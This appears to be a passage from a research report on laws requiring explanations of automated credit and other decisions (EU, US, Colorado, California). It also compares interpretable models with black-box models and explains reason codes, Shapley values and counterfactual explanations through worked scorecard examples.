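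It is less clear whether the postponement affects Article 86. The Commission proposed to delay the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the duties of developers and deployers, including Articles 13 and 26. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the Commission did not propose to delay. On this reading, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. A bank could object that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, so an applicant cannot yet invoke Article 86. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The wording slightly supports the applicant, but the bank's objection is serious. Anyone who intends to rely on the article should first check the starting dates in Article 113 of the amended Act.

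If the applicant is right, the deployer would already owe her an explanation, but its supplier would have until December 2027 to provide the instructions needed for a good one. If the decision was solely automated, she would do better to use Article 15 of the GDPR, whose meaning the Court has settled.

### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

American credit law entitles each refused applicant to the lender's reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If it refuses her, it must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. It must give the principal reasons and make them specific, so it cannot just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

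The official commentary on the regulation allows such a statement to be short. It says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. The lender may write "length of residence", for example, without adding that her residence was too short. But it must disclose the actual reasons, such as the age of her car, even if she cannot see what they have to do with credit.

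The commentary thus anticipates the complaint from Hesse about flats and finances but does not answer it. The American applicant learns that her length of residence counted, which she could not learn from a general list of criteria. She does not learn what the cut-off was, how many more years she would need, or why length of residence should matter to a lender. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the bureau and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. Together, the two laws work well for correcting wrong data and reasonably well for contesting decisions, but they give people little help in judging whether the rule behind a decision is justified.

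A lender with a scorecard can find the principal reasons by checking where the applicant lost the most points. Lenders with more complex models have to calculate the reasons some other way. In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in September 2023, the Bureau said that a lender may not choose the closest reason from the checklist of common reasons in the regulation's sample form if the real reason is not listed. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

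Neither circular has the force of a regulation, and the Bureau can withdraw such guidance quickly. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. Anyone citing the circulars should first check that they are still in effect. The duty to give specific principal reasons does not depend on them, because it is in Regulation B, which makes no exception for complex models. Without the circulars, though, a lender would have more room to argue about how specific a reason must be.

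The rule covers only credit. An employer that rejects an applicant because of a software ranking has no comparable federal duty to give its principal reasons, but states have begun to impose similar duties.

### Colorado moves the reasons to the reviewer

Colorado's 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, would have extended something like the credit rule to decisions about jobs, housing, insurance and other important matters. After an adverse decision, the deployer would have had to give the person a statement of the main reasons, including how and how much the system contributed, what type of data it processed, and where the data came from. The person would have received both facts about the system and reasons for her case in one document. She could also have corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review where technically feasible.

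The 2026 statute that replaces it leaves the principal reasons out of the notice that a refused person receives within thirty days. She receives the data categories only if she asks for them, and the deployer has to pass on only what the developer has supplied. If the deployer withholds something as a trade secret, it must tell her, but unlike in CK's case, it need not show the secret to a court or regulator first.

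The "principal factors" remain only in the Colorado General Assembly's definition of meaningful human review, which requires the reviewer to be able to understand them. The reviewer must also look at the primary evidence, avoid defaulting to the software's output, and have the authority to overturn the decision. The deployer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the reviewer does not have to tell the applicant what the factors were.

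This exchange is good for some people, such as the welfare applicants in Indiana who were missing a signature. It is worse for someone who wants to know what to change before she applies again, or who suspects discrimination and needs evidence. She also has to decide whether to ask for a review without knowing what she would be disputing. If the software predicted that she would be a poor tenant, she cannot demand that the prediction itself be corrected, because the right to correction excludes opinions, predictions and scores.

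The attorney general must issue rules by 1 January 2027, when the new duties take effect. The legislature wants people to receive "meaningful and understandable information" about decisions, and it suggested rules on the data categories, how to describe the software's role, and examples for different sectors. It did not suggest rules on giving reasons for individual decisions. The list of suggestions is not exhaustive, but the attorney general's task is to clarify the disclosures already in the statute, so a rule that restored the requirement to give the principal reasons could be challenged as a new duty.

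Loan applicants in Colorado will still get the principal reasons for an adverse decision, because Regulation B requires lenders to give them. A lender can use its federal notice to comply with both laws if the notice also meets Colorado's requirements, for instance by including a sentence about the software's role. Insurers and health-care providers have their own arrangements and are largely exempt. A rejected tenant or job applicant may therefore learn much less about the decision than a rejected borrower, even if the same kind of model produced both decisions.

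Enforcement is limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties, and the statute gives individuals no right to sue. Until 2030, a deployer usually has sixty days to fix a violation that the attorney general considers curable, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

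### California's right of access

California's privacy agency completed regulations on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. Significant decisions are those about lending, housing, education, employment and health care.

Before using the technology, a business must tell people its purpose, how it works and which categories of personal information affect the output. It must also tell them about their right to opt out. In some cases a business does not have to offer the opt-out, for example if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Unlike the GDPR notice alone, the opt-out gives people a choice they can make with the information.

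Afterwards, a person can ask for access. The business must then explain its purpose in using the technology on her, how the technology processed her information to produce an output about her, and how the business used that output in the decision. This resembles what the Court of Justice found Article 15 to require, and goes further than Colorado's statute. The business may also include the output and the parameters behind it. It may leave out trade secrets, and the regulations do not provide for an authority to assess a trade secret claim before the business withholds the information.

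California's right is limited in two ways. The regulations cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a business has no duty under them if an employee knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. Colorado's test of material influence covers many such cases. California's privacy statute also exempts much of the personal information that banks and credit bureaus handle under federal financial privacy and credit reporting law. A refused borrower may therefore have to rely on Regulation B, while a rejected job applicant can use the Californian right if no employee took a real part in the decision.

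### The duties compared

None of these laws expressly entitles a refused applicant to know the cut-off, the system's error profile or the deployer's reasons for choosing its rule. Anyone designing a disclosure duty to let people judge whether a rule is justified will therefore have to write most of it from scratch. Existing law provides more to build on for duties meant to help people contest or correct decisions.

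| Law | Facts about the system | Reasons for the case | Who receives them | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | That automated decisions take place, the logic involved, likely consequences | None | Affected person, unprompted | In force; the pending exemption would not cover automated decisions |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The same | How her data led to the result; a counterfactual may be enough | Affected person, on request | In force; wider grounds for rejecting requests under negotiation |
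| AI Act, Article 13 | Purpose, accuracy, known risks, performance for groups | None | Deployer | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role in the procedure | Main elements of the decision | Affected person, on request | Not in the chapter that the Commission proposed to postpone, but dependent on its classification rules |
| Regulation B | None | Specific principal reasons | Refused credit applicant | In force |
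| Colorado, 2024 law | The system's contribution, types and sources of data | Principal reasons | Affected person | Replaced by the 2026 statute |
| Colorado, 2026 statute | The system's role; on request, its name, version and developer and the types and sources of data | Principal factors, for the human reviewer only | Affected person and reviewer | Applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 |
| California regulations | Purpose, how the technology works, categories of data | How it processed her data and how the business used the output | Affected person; reasons on request | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |

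## Test whether the disclosed rules settle an individual case

When a law requires a bank to publish its lending criteria, the published information might let applicants work out before they apply whether the bank will lend to them, or it might leave all of them unable to tell. Someone drafting a disclosure duty can find out in advance which will happen by asking what an applicant could infer about her own result from that information and the facts about herself.

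### The settlement test

Many models can fit the same disclosure. If a bank discloses only that it considers income, it may require 15,000 euros a year or 50,000. A disclosure settles a person's case only if every model consistent with it gives that person the same result.

In symbols, let D be the disclosure, x the facts the bank holds about the person, and M(D) the set of all models consistent with D. A model f turns the facts x into a result f(x), here "approve" or "refuse". The disclosure D settles her case if

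f(x) = g(x) for every f and g in M(D).

If the disclosure is true, M(D) includes the bank's real model, so the result on which all the models agree is the one she will get. A false disclosure may lead her to calculate the wrong result with no reason to doubt it. She also needs x as the bank has recorded it, because her result can differ from the bank's if she uses different facts.

A refused applicant already knows the decision, f(x). She is more likely to wonder what the bank would have decided if one of her facts had been different. The same test applies to that question, with the changed facts in place of x.

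### Four disclosures about one scorecard

Suppose a bank uses the following scorecard and approves anyone with 70 points or more.

| Fact | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | Under 20,000 euros: 10 | 20,000 to 35,000 euros: 25 | More than 35,000 euros: 40 |
| Time at current address | Under two years: 5 | Two to five years: 15 | More than five years: 25 |
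| Missed payments | More than one: 0 | One: 15 | None: 35 |

An applicant earns 28,000 euros, has lived at her address for one year and has missed one payment. She scores 25 + 5 + 15 = 45, and the bank refuses her.

If the bank publishes only the types of data it uses (income, residence and payment history), she can infer nothing about her result. She is refused under the real scorecard but would be approved if its cut-off were 40, and both versions fit the description. SCHUFA describes its older industry scores in roughly this way. It adds that the number, type and duration of payment defaults "can be included", which leaves open whether they were included for a particular person. The older scores drew on about 250 data points, according to PwC Legal, so even a full list would have been hard to use.

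The bank might instead list its criteria in order of importance, measured by the difference between the highest and lowest points for each. Missed payments come first (35), then income (30), then time at the address (20). This list could easily mislead the applicant into thinking that her address had little to do with the refusal. She is in the lowest band for time at her address, so she lost all 20 points there compared with someone in the highest band for everything. She lost the same number for her missed payment and 15 for her income.

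She could not work out her result from the ranking even if the bank also disclosed the cut-off and the highest and lowest points for each fact. Another bank might give 35 points instead of 25 for a middle income, and 30 instead of 15 for one missed payment. Its ranking, cut-off, and highest and lowest points would be the same, but she would score exactly 70 and get the loan.

Suppose the bank told her that the three facts had "equal weighting", the phrase that the credit agency used in CK's case. On any ordinary reading this would be false, but she could not tell that from the phrase and her refusal. Even if it were true, the phrase would not settle her case. A scorecard might give 0 points for the lowest band of each fact and 30 for the highest, with a cut-off of 45. The three facts have equal weight whether the middle band is worth 15 points or 25, but at 15 she scores 30 and the bank refuses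 her, while at 25 she scores 50 and the bank approves her.

Only one model fits the full table and its cut-off, so publishing both settles her case and everyone else's. She can redo the sum and try out changes.

| Change | New total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income above 35,000 euros | 60 | Refused |
| Two to five years at the address | 55 | Refused |
| More than five years at the address | 65 | Refused |
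| No missed payment | 65 | Refused |
| Income above 35,000 euros and two to five years at the address | 70 | Approved |
| Two to five years at the address and no missed payment | 75 | Approved |
| Income above 35,000 euros and no missed payment | 80 | Approved |

No single change would have been enough, but any two would. Without knowing this, she might wait until she had lived at the same address for more than five years and apply again with only 65 points. A higher income and a second year at her address would bring her to exactly 70, so the bank must disclose whether 70 is enough. It should also disclose how long a missed payment counts, because she can only wait for it to lapse.

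If the bank published the points without the cut-off, she would know her total of 45 and could infer from the refusal that the bank requires more, but she could not tell whether 65 would be enough.

A much shorter disclosure can settle some people's cases. Anyone with more than one missed payment can score at most 65, so the bank refuses all of them whatever their income or address. It could announce this in one sentence without revealing any point values, and those people would know that they would be refused. The applicant with one missed payment still couldn't work out the bank's decision from that sentence.

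### When nobody can trace the result

If a bank published every setting of a complex model, the disclosure would settle every case, because only one model would fit it. But the applicant might be no better off. For example, a model might have 500 decision trees and put each applicant through six yes-or-no tests per tree. The complete model could contain 31,500 tests and 32,000 numbers. To work out her own result, an applicant would have to carry out 3,000 tests and add up 500 numbers. At ten seconds each, the tests alone would take her more than eight hours.

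Going through the trees would only confirm that the bank had refused her. She could not see which fact had counted most against her, because facts have no fixed weights in such a model. To find out whether another year at her address would help, she would have to go through the trees again. A computer can do all this in a moment, but she would then depend on whoever ran it for her.

Disclosure can therefore replace an explanation only if it settles the case and the person can follow the steps from her facts to her result. (Whether people can really do this, even with a short table, is a matter for experiments.)

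With a newer kind of model, the tabular foundation model, even a computer could not work out the applicant's result from the published settings alone. The developer trains the model once on a vast number of tables, most of them artificial. A bank then gives it records of past borrowers and their outcomes, together with the new applicant's facts, and the model makes a prediction without further training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prediction depends on both the pretrained model and the records supplied with the request. To settle the applicant's case, the bank would have to publish those records too, and they are other people's personal data. Her result might also change when the bank added last month's borrowers, even if the model stayed the same.

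*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) makes part of this process visible. It describes a version of the model in which each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes, and anyone with access can inspect the weights. Its accuracy on 55 datasets was 82.88 percent, within 0.2 percent of the original model's. A bank's staff could use it to see which past borrowers counted most against an applicant. They would still not know why the model treated those borrowers as similar to her, and they probably could not show her those borrowers' files.

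### The case for interpretable models

A deployer can avoid the problem by choosing a model that people can follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that deployers should do this whenever the stakes are high, instead of building a complex model and explaining it afterwards. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, the deployer could use it instead of the model. If an explanation method agrees with the model for 90 percent of people, it is wrong about the other 10 percent, and a refused applicant cannot tell which group they are in.

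Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, particularly when the data are tables of meaningful facts such as income and missed payments. Deployers usually make that claim to justify a complex model. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, which requires more than 130 items of information. Using data from Broward County in Florida, a program called CORELS produced a model with similar error rates and only three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant could check this prediction in seconds. With COMPAS, Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype one item in a hundred, more than half of all forms contain a mistake.

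COMPAS is a poor test of whether complex learned models are necessary. Rudin notes that experts designed it without machine learning, and that it would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it. It is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, which disclosure can change.

Rudin's example from credit is better. In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on the data, and one that she built with colleagues won a prize.

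Rudin expects the same in many other fields because, with a limited set of past records, many different kinds of models usually predict about equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set and argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to follow. A bank therefore has reason to look for such a model, but it cannot know whether its own data allow one until it has tried.

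Searching for a suitable interpretable model takes effort. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. The methods that aim for the sparsest models took much longer to train. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, no method consistently performed best. A bank should therefore expect to try several, and a regulator would be unwise to prescribe one.

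An interpretable model can be long. Rudin describes a lender that refuses anyone who meets at least one condition on a list, such as having at least four past bad accounts, or one bad account and a short credit history. The list might contain hundreds of conditions, but the lender needs to show a refused applicant only one that she meets, because that condition settles her case. Knowing that one condition is less useful for planning, since she may meet others and be refused again after addressing it.

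### What interpretability costs in accuracy

Models for tabular data have improved considerably since Rudin wrote, so her claim needs newer evidence. Most comparisons use a measure called the AUC. This is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as a greater risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

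*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds of model, including two that people can follow, on 51 datasets. Logistic regression, which gives each fact a fixed weight, is the closer of the two to a scorecard. An explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each fact, adds up the values from the curves, and may also include terms for pairs of facts. The table shows the AUC of these two models on five of the datasets, after tuning.

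| Dataset | Logistic regression | Explainable boosting machine | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit (the FICO competition's data) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| German consumer credit | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Credit card defaults in Taiwan | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Bankruptcies of Polish companies | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.981 |
| Whether drivers accept a coupon | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 |

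On the home-equity data, the best model ranked only about two more pairs per thousand correctly than the boosting machine did. The difference on the German data was smaller than the usual variation between test runs. But the boosting machine ranked 17 fewer pairs per thousand correctly than the best model on the bankruptcy data and 45 fewer on the coupon data, so Rudin's claim does not hold for every table of meaningful facts.

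The results also depend heavily on what counts as interpretable. On the Taiwanese data, logistic regression did much worse than the boosting machine, but the boosting machine is harder to follow. The dataset contains 23 facts about each customer, so a customer who wanted to recalculate her score would have to read a value from each of 23 curves, and perhaps from some charts that combine two facts. A bank cannot cite such a model's accuracy as evidence that a three-line table would do as well.

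Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. The best, a foundation model for tabular data called TabPFN-3, had an average AUC of 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost, a leading model that combines many decision trees. The comparison did not include an explainable boosting machine. In a further test on six large datasets, with the default rate set at 15 percent, TabPFN-3 reached 0.783, CatBoost 0.770 and logistic regression 0.716. This is strong evidence that the simplest models can be noticeably less accurate in lending. It probably overstates how much accuracy a scorecard loses, because a scorecard's bands can capture some patterns that a single fixed weight misses.

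When the researchers reduced defaults to one loan in 400, logistic regression slightly outperformed CatBoost, although TabPFN-3 stayed ahead of both. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression's average error was close to zero. The underestimate matters little to a bank that only ranks applicants, but a bank that uses the predictions to set aside capital would have to correct them.

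Rankings of models can make small differences look large. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *TabAbax* that their table foundation model came 11th of 99 entries on the TabArena leaderboard. Its rating was 1,676, compared with 1,000 for a standard random forest (an older model that combines many decision trees). On this scale, a model with a 400-point lead should win ten comparisons for every one it loses. The rating depends on how often a model wins, not by how much, so a model could come top by ranking just two more pairs in a thousand correctly than any other model on every dataset.

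The evidence from outside lending is also mixed. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.8430, against 0.8440 for a tabular foundation model. The boosting machine scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the foundation model needed about 19 minutes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a larger gap, 0.917 for a black box against 0.900 for an interpretable additive model. It treats this gap as a real loss and concludes that an accurate black box with good explanations may be the better choice.

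Two studies measured directly how interpretable rules affect decisions. In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) used small decision trees to assign unemployed people in Switzerland to training programmes. Making the rules both interpretable and fairer reduced average employment chances relatively little. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tested interpretable rules for allocating donated kidneys. The rules resolved 93.5 percent of cases, but the average cost of the decisions was 9.1 percent higher than with a black box. Most of the extra cost came from a group of less certain cases, and the rules added almost none in the clearer ones. A bank could divide its applications in the same way, using a published table for the clear cases and giving the rest more attention.

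A lender with ordinary data on its customers can often use an additive model with little loss of accuracy, but may lose considerably more with a very short scorecard. This also harms applicants, because a less accurate model refuses more people who would have repaid. Applicants may also find a short published table easier to game, although Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed.

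Since the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model varies so much from one dataset to another, a law should make deployers measure it on their own data. Rudin suggests two ways to do this. The stricter rule would bar a deployer from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The milder rule would only require the deployer to report how accurate interpretable models were. The milder rule is easier to introduce, but a deployer that wants to keep its black box has little reason to build a good alternative, so a regulator would need the power to have someone else try to build one.

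### Inputs that come from other models

A simple scorecard may depend on a model that nobody can follow. Suppose the bank keeps its scorecard but, instead of asking applicants their income, uses a learned model to estimate it from their account transactions. The model puts the applicant's income at 19,000 euros instead of 28,000, so she gets 10 points for it instead of 25, and her total falls from 45 to 30. If the bank tells her the estimate, she can compare it with what she earns and see that it is wrong. But if the bank replaced time at the address with a "transaction risk" that a model rated low, medium or high, she would have nothing to compare the rating with.

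The bank's rule is now f(x, h(z)), where z is her transactions and h is the model that rates them. If the bank publishes f, she can work out her decision only if she also knows h(z), and even then she cannot tell how her transactions led to that rating. Lenders' rules commonly take this form when they use a credit bureau's score alongside their own data. An applicant can trace SCHUFA's new score to her own record because SCHUFA has published the points, but she could not trace the older scores.

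Banning such inputs would rule out methods that may help people whose credit history is too short for an ordinary assessment. Baesens and colleagues cite research on predicting defaults from social media posts, psychometric tests and written text. A scorecard cannot use a page of text until a model has turned it into a number. Rudin has worked on interpretable models for images that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, but she accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for such data than for tables.

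A disclosure duty should therefore apply to each computed input as well as to the final table. The bank should identify which lines of its scorecard come from a model, tell the applicant the values it used for her, and let her dispute them. If the bank cannot publish rules she could follow for one of these inputs, she needs an explanation of how it arrived at her value, even if the rest of the scorecard is simple.

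## Explain the individual decision when the rules do not settle it

If an applicant cannot work out her result from a bank's published rules, the bank has to tell her which facts led to the refusal. It can give her reason codes, which are short phrases such as "length of residence". It can use feature attribution to divide the shortfall in her score among the facts about her. Or it can give her a counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would have got her the loan. These methods may point to different facts even when none is wrong, and the bank usually decides which explanation she sees.

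### Reason codes

A lender chooses reason codes from a scorecard by comparing the applicant's points with those of other people. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on American refusal notices, describes two acceptable comparisons. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the cut-off, or furthest below the average of all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

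Suppose the bank has calculated these averages to compare with the points of the applicant who scored 45 on its scorecard:

| Fact | Her points | Average just above the cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 25 | 28 | 3 | 30 | 5 |
| Time at address | 5 | 12 | 7 | 19 | 14 |
| Missed payments | 15 | 32 | 17 | 21 | 6 |

She fell furthest behind on her missed payment when compared with people who barely passed, and on her address when compared with everyone. The commentary allows either comparison, so the bank could list either reason first. In this case, the notice could list all three facts. But a lender that scores twenty facts and gives only four reasons, as the commentary suggests, has to leave most of them out, and its choice of comparison may determine which ones the applicant hears about.

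The lender can at least calculate each shortfall separately, because the points on a scorecard add up. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from the American bank Wells Fargo, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) point out that this stops working when the effect of one fact depends on another, even in an otherwise simple model.

### A refusal that depends on two facts together

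Suppose the bank replaces its scorecard with a model in which facts interact, and keeps the cut-off at 70. A reference applicant with no missed payment, a long time at her address and a high income scores 90. A missed payment alone lowers the score by 10 points and a short time at the address alone doesn't change it, but the two together lower it by 30. A low income always lowers it by 5. The refused applicant has all three disadvantages and scores 55.

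| Missed payment | Short time at address | Low income | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 90 | Approved |
| Yes | No | No | 80 | Approved |
| No | Yes | No | 90 | Approved |
| No | No | Yes | 85 | Approved |
| Yes | Yes | No | 60 | Refused |
| Yes | No | Yes | 75 | Approved |
| No | Yes | Yes | 85 | Approved |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 55 | Refused |

The table shows that the bank refuses anyone who has both a missed payment and a short time at the address, whatever their income. The bank could tell her this in one sentence, and no other explanation would serve her better. But a model that uses twenty yes-or-no facts has more than a million possible combinations, and many of the facts may interact at once. Lenders with such models therefore often use methods that give each fact a single number.

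### Shapley values

The best-known of these methods is SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*). It is based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the facts about the applicant, and the result is the 35-point difference between her score and the reference applicant's.

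The calculation starts with the reference applicant and swaps in the refused applicant's facts one at a time, measuring how far each swap lowers the score. The size of each drop depends on the order. If the missed payment is swapped in before the short time at the address, it lowers the score by 10 points and the address then lowers it by another 20. If the address is swapped in first, the score doesn't change, and the missed payment then lowers it by 30. There are six possible orders for the three facts, and the missed payment comes before the address in half of them. The average drop is therefore (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points for the missed payment and (20 + 0) / 2 = 10 for the address. Low income lowers the score by 5 in every order. The three values, 20, 10 and 5, add up to the missing 35 points.

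For any number of facts n, the value of fact i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ c(S ∪ {i}) − c(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other facts, including the empty set. |S| is the number of facts in S, and c(S) is the number of points lost when the facts in S take the refused applicant's values and all the others keep the reference applicant's. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in S come before fact i. For the missed payment, S can be empty, the address alone, income alone, or both, which gives

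(1/3 × 10) + (1/6 × 30) + (1/6 × 10) + (1/3 × 30) = 20.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that give each fact a number and add the numbers up, only this method meets three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's output, a missing fact must get zero, and a fact's number must not fall if the model changes so that the fact matters at least as much in every combination. This result, often cited in favour of SHAP, applies only after somebody has decided what stands in for a "missing" fact. Lundberg and Lee average over the values in a dataset. Nair and colleagues use a single reference record, as in the example here, because the lender then only has to run the model on a series of mixed records.

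Calculating Shapley values exactly takes eight runs of the model for three facts but could take over a million for twenty, so software often estimates them from a sample of combinations. LIME, another widely used method, also relies on sampling. It runs the model on many altered copies of the applicant's record and fits a simple weighted formula to the results, counting the copies most like her record most heavily. The formula's weights serve as the explanation, but with LIME's usual settings they are generally not Shapley values.

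Shapley values divide an applicant's shortfall among the reasons for it, so they are a poor guide to what she should change. She could easily misread a value as the number of points she would gain by fixing that problem. Staying longer at her address would raise her score from 55 to 75 and get her the loan, but her short time there has a value of only 10, so she might conclude that she would reach just 65 and still be refused. Low income is also listed as a reason, with a value of 5, but a higher income alone would raise her score only to 60, which is too low for the loan.

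### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have had to be different for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. The bank can tell her this without describing how its model works, which is partly why the paper proposes counterfactuals as a way around the difficulties of explaining complex systems. The EU's Court of Justice has since suggested that a counterfactual explanation might satisfy the GDPR.

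To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an altered record x′ that gets the desired score y′ while staying as close as possible to the real record x. Wachter and colleagues express this as

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the bank's model, which stays fixed. The squared term grows as the altered record's score moves away from the target y′, and d measures how far the altered record is from the real one. λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to d. In practice the program solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time until the score is close enough to y′.

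The answer depends heavily on how the program measures distance. If it simply added up differences, one euro of income would count as much as one year at an address. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

where the sum runs over all the facts k. MAD(k) is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between one person's value for that fact and the middle value for everyone. If it is 8,000 euros for income and two years for time at an address, then a raise of 4,000 euros is a distance of 0.5, while three more years at the address is 1.5. The program would recommend the raise. The applicant might find it much easier to stay where she is, because the formula measures how much people differ and takes no account of how hard it is to change. It does tend to alter only a few facts, which keeps the explanation short.

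Wachter and colleagues used a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, admission test scores and race. They tried several distance measures in searching for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance and race limited to its two recorded values, the search produced an earlier grade average of 8.4 for one student and minus 1.6 for another. With the weighted distance, it kept those grades the same and changed the test scores to plausible values. It also changed the race of both Black students among the five examples to white, which exposed the network's dependence on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to get a different result.

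The bank's applicant has two counterfactuals that each change a single fact. She would have scored 85 without the missed payment and 75 with a longer time at her address. If a credit bureau recorded the missed payment by mistake, she needs to know about it so that she can dispute it. If the record is correct, she can only wait for it to lapse, and it is more useful for her to know that the bank would approve her once she had lived at her address for longer. If the bank gave her only one counterfactual, it could be true and still lead her to take the wrong step. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals for this kind of reason.

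### Why correct explanations differ

The Shapley values depend on the reference applicant, and the bank could reasonably have chosen a different one. An applicant whose only disadvantage is a short time at her address also scores 90. The refused applicant loses 30 points relative to her for the missed payment, 5 for income and nothing for time at address, because both have been at their addresses only a short time. If the reference applicant's only disadvantage were a missed payment, the missed payment would drop out of the reasons instead.

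| Reference applicant | Her score | Missed payment | Short time at address | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disadvantages | 90 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Short time at address | 90 | 30 | 0 | 5 |
| Missed payment | 80 | 0 | 20 | 5 |

The bank would approve all three reference applicants, and each row correctly explains the gap between one of them and the refused applicant. An applicant who received only the second row would not learn that staying at her address could get her the loan.

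Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same effect in simulated credit records. One applicant had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue debt) and was using 53 percent of her revolving credit, such as credit cards. When the researchers compared her with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, her delinquency contributed most to the shortfall. They then used the same record and model to compare her with passing applicants whose payment histories were more like hers. These applicants used 27 percent of their credit on average, and her credit use became the leading reason.

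Sudjianto and Burakov also separate the reasons for a low score from evidence about risk. Once a lender knows about an applicant's late payments, her heavy use of credit may add little information about whether she will default, even if the model takes many points off for it. An applicant who wants to argue that the model treats her unfairly may care more about how much each factor adds to the prediction than about how many points it took off, but a refusal notice does not include that information.

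*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) objects to using these explanations in disputes mainly because the party providing them can choose among several correct ones. An engineer looking for faults in her own model wants the most informative explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan would rather give one that the applicant cannot use against it. The bank can influence the explanation by choosing the method, its settings, the reference data, and even the model itself, since several models may predict equally well.

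Bordt and colleagues tested some of these choices on standard datasets. Four attribution methods gave markedly different explanations of the same prediction by the same model. On German credit data, a common type of black-box model had more than 100 counterfactuals for each applicant. When the researchers generated counterfactuals for one model and tried them on another that had reached the same decision about the same person, fewer than half changed the second model's decision. The same problem could affect an applicant who follows a bank's advice for two years, because the bank may have replaced its model by the time she applies again.

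They conclude that a complex model has no single true reason for a decision, so an examiner cannot show that the bank picked the wrong one. This is convincing, but some explanations are still false. If the bank told its applicant that low income accounted for most of her shortfall, it would be wrong no matter which approved applicant it compared her with, because low income never lowers a score by more than 5 points. An examiner can reject such an explanation even if several correct ones remain.

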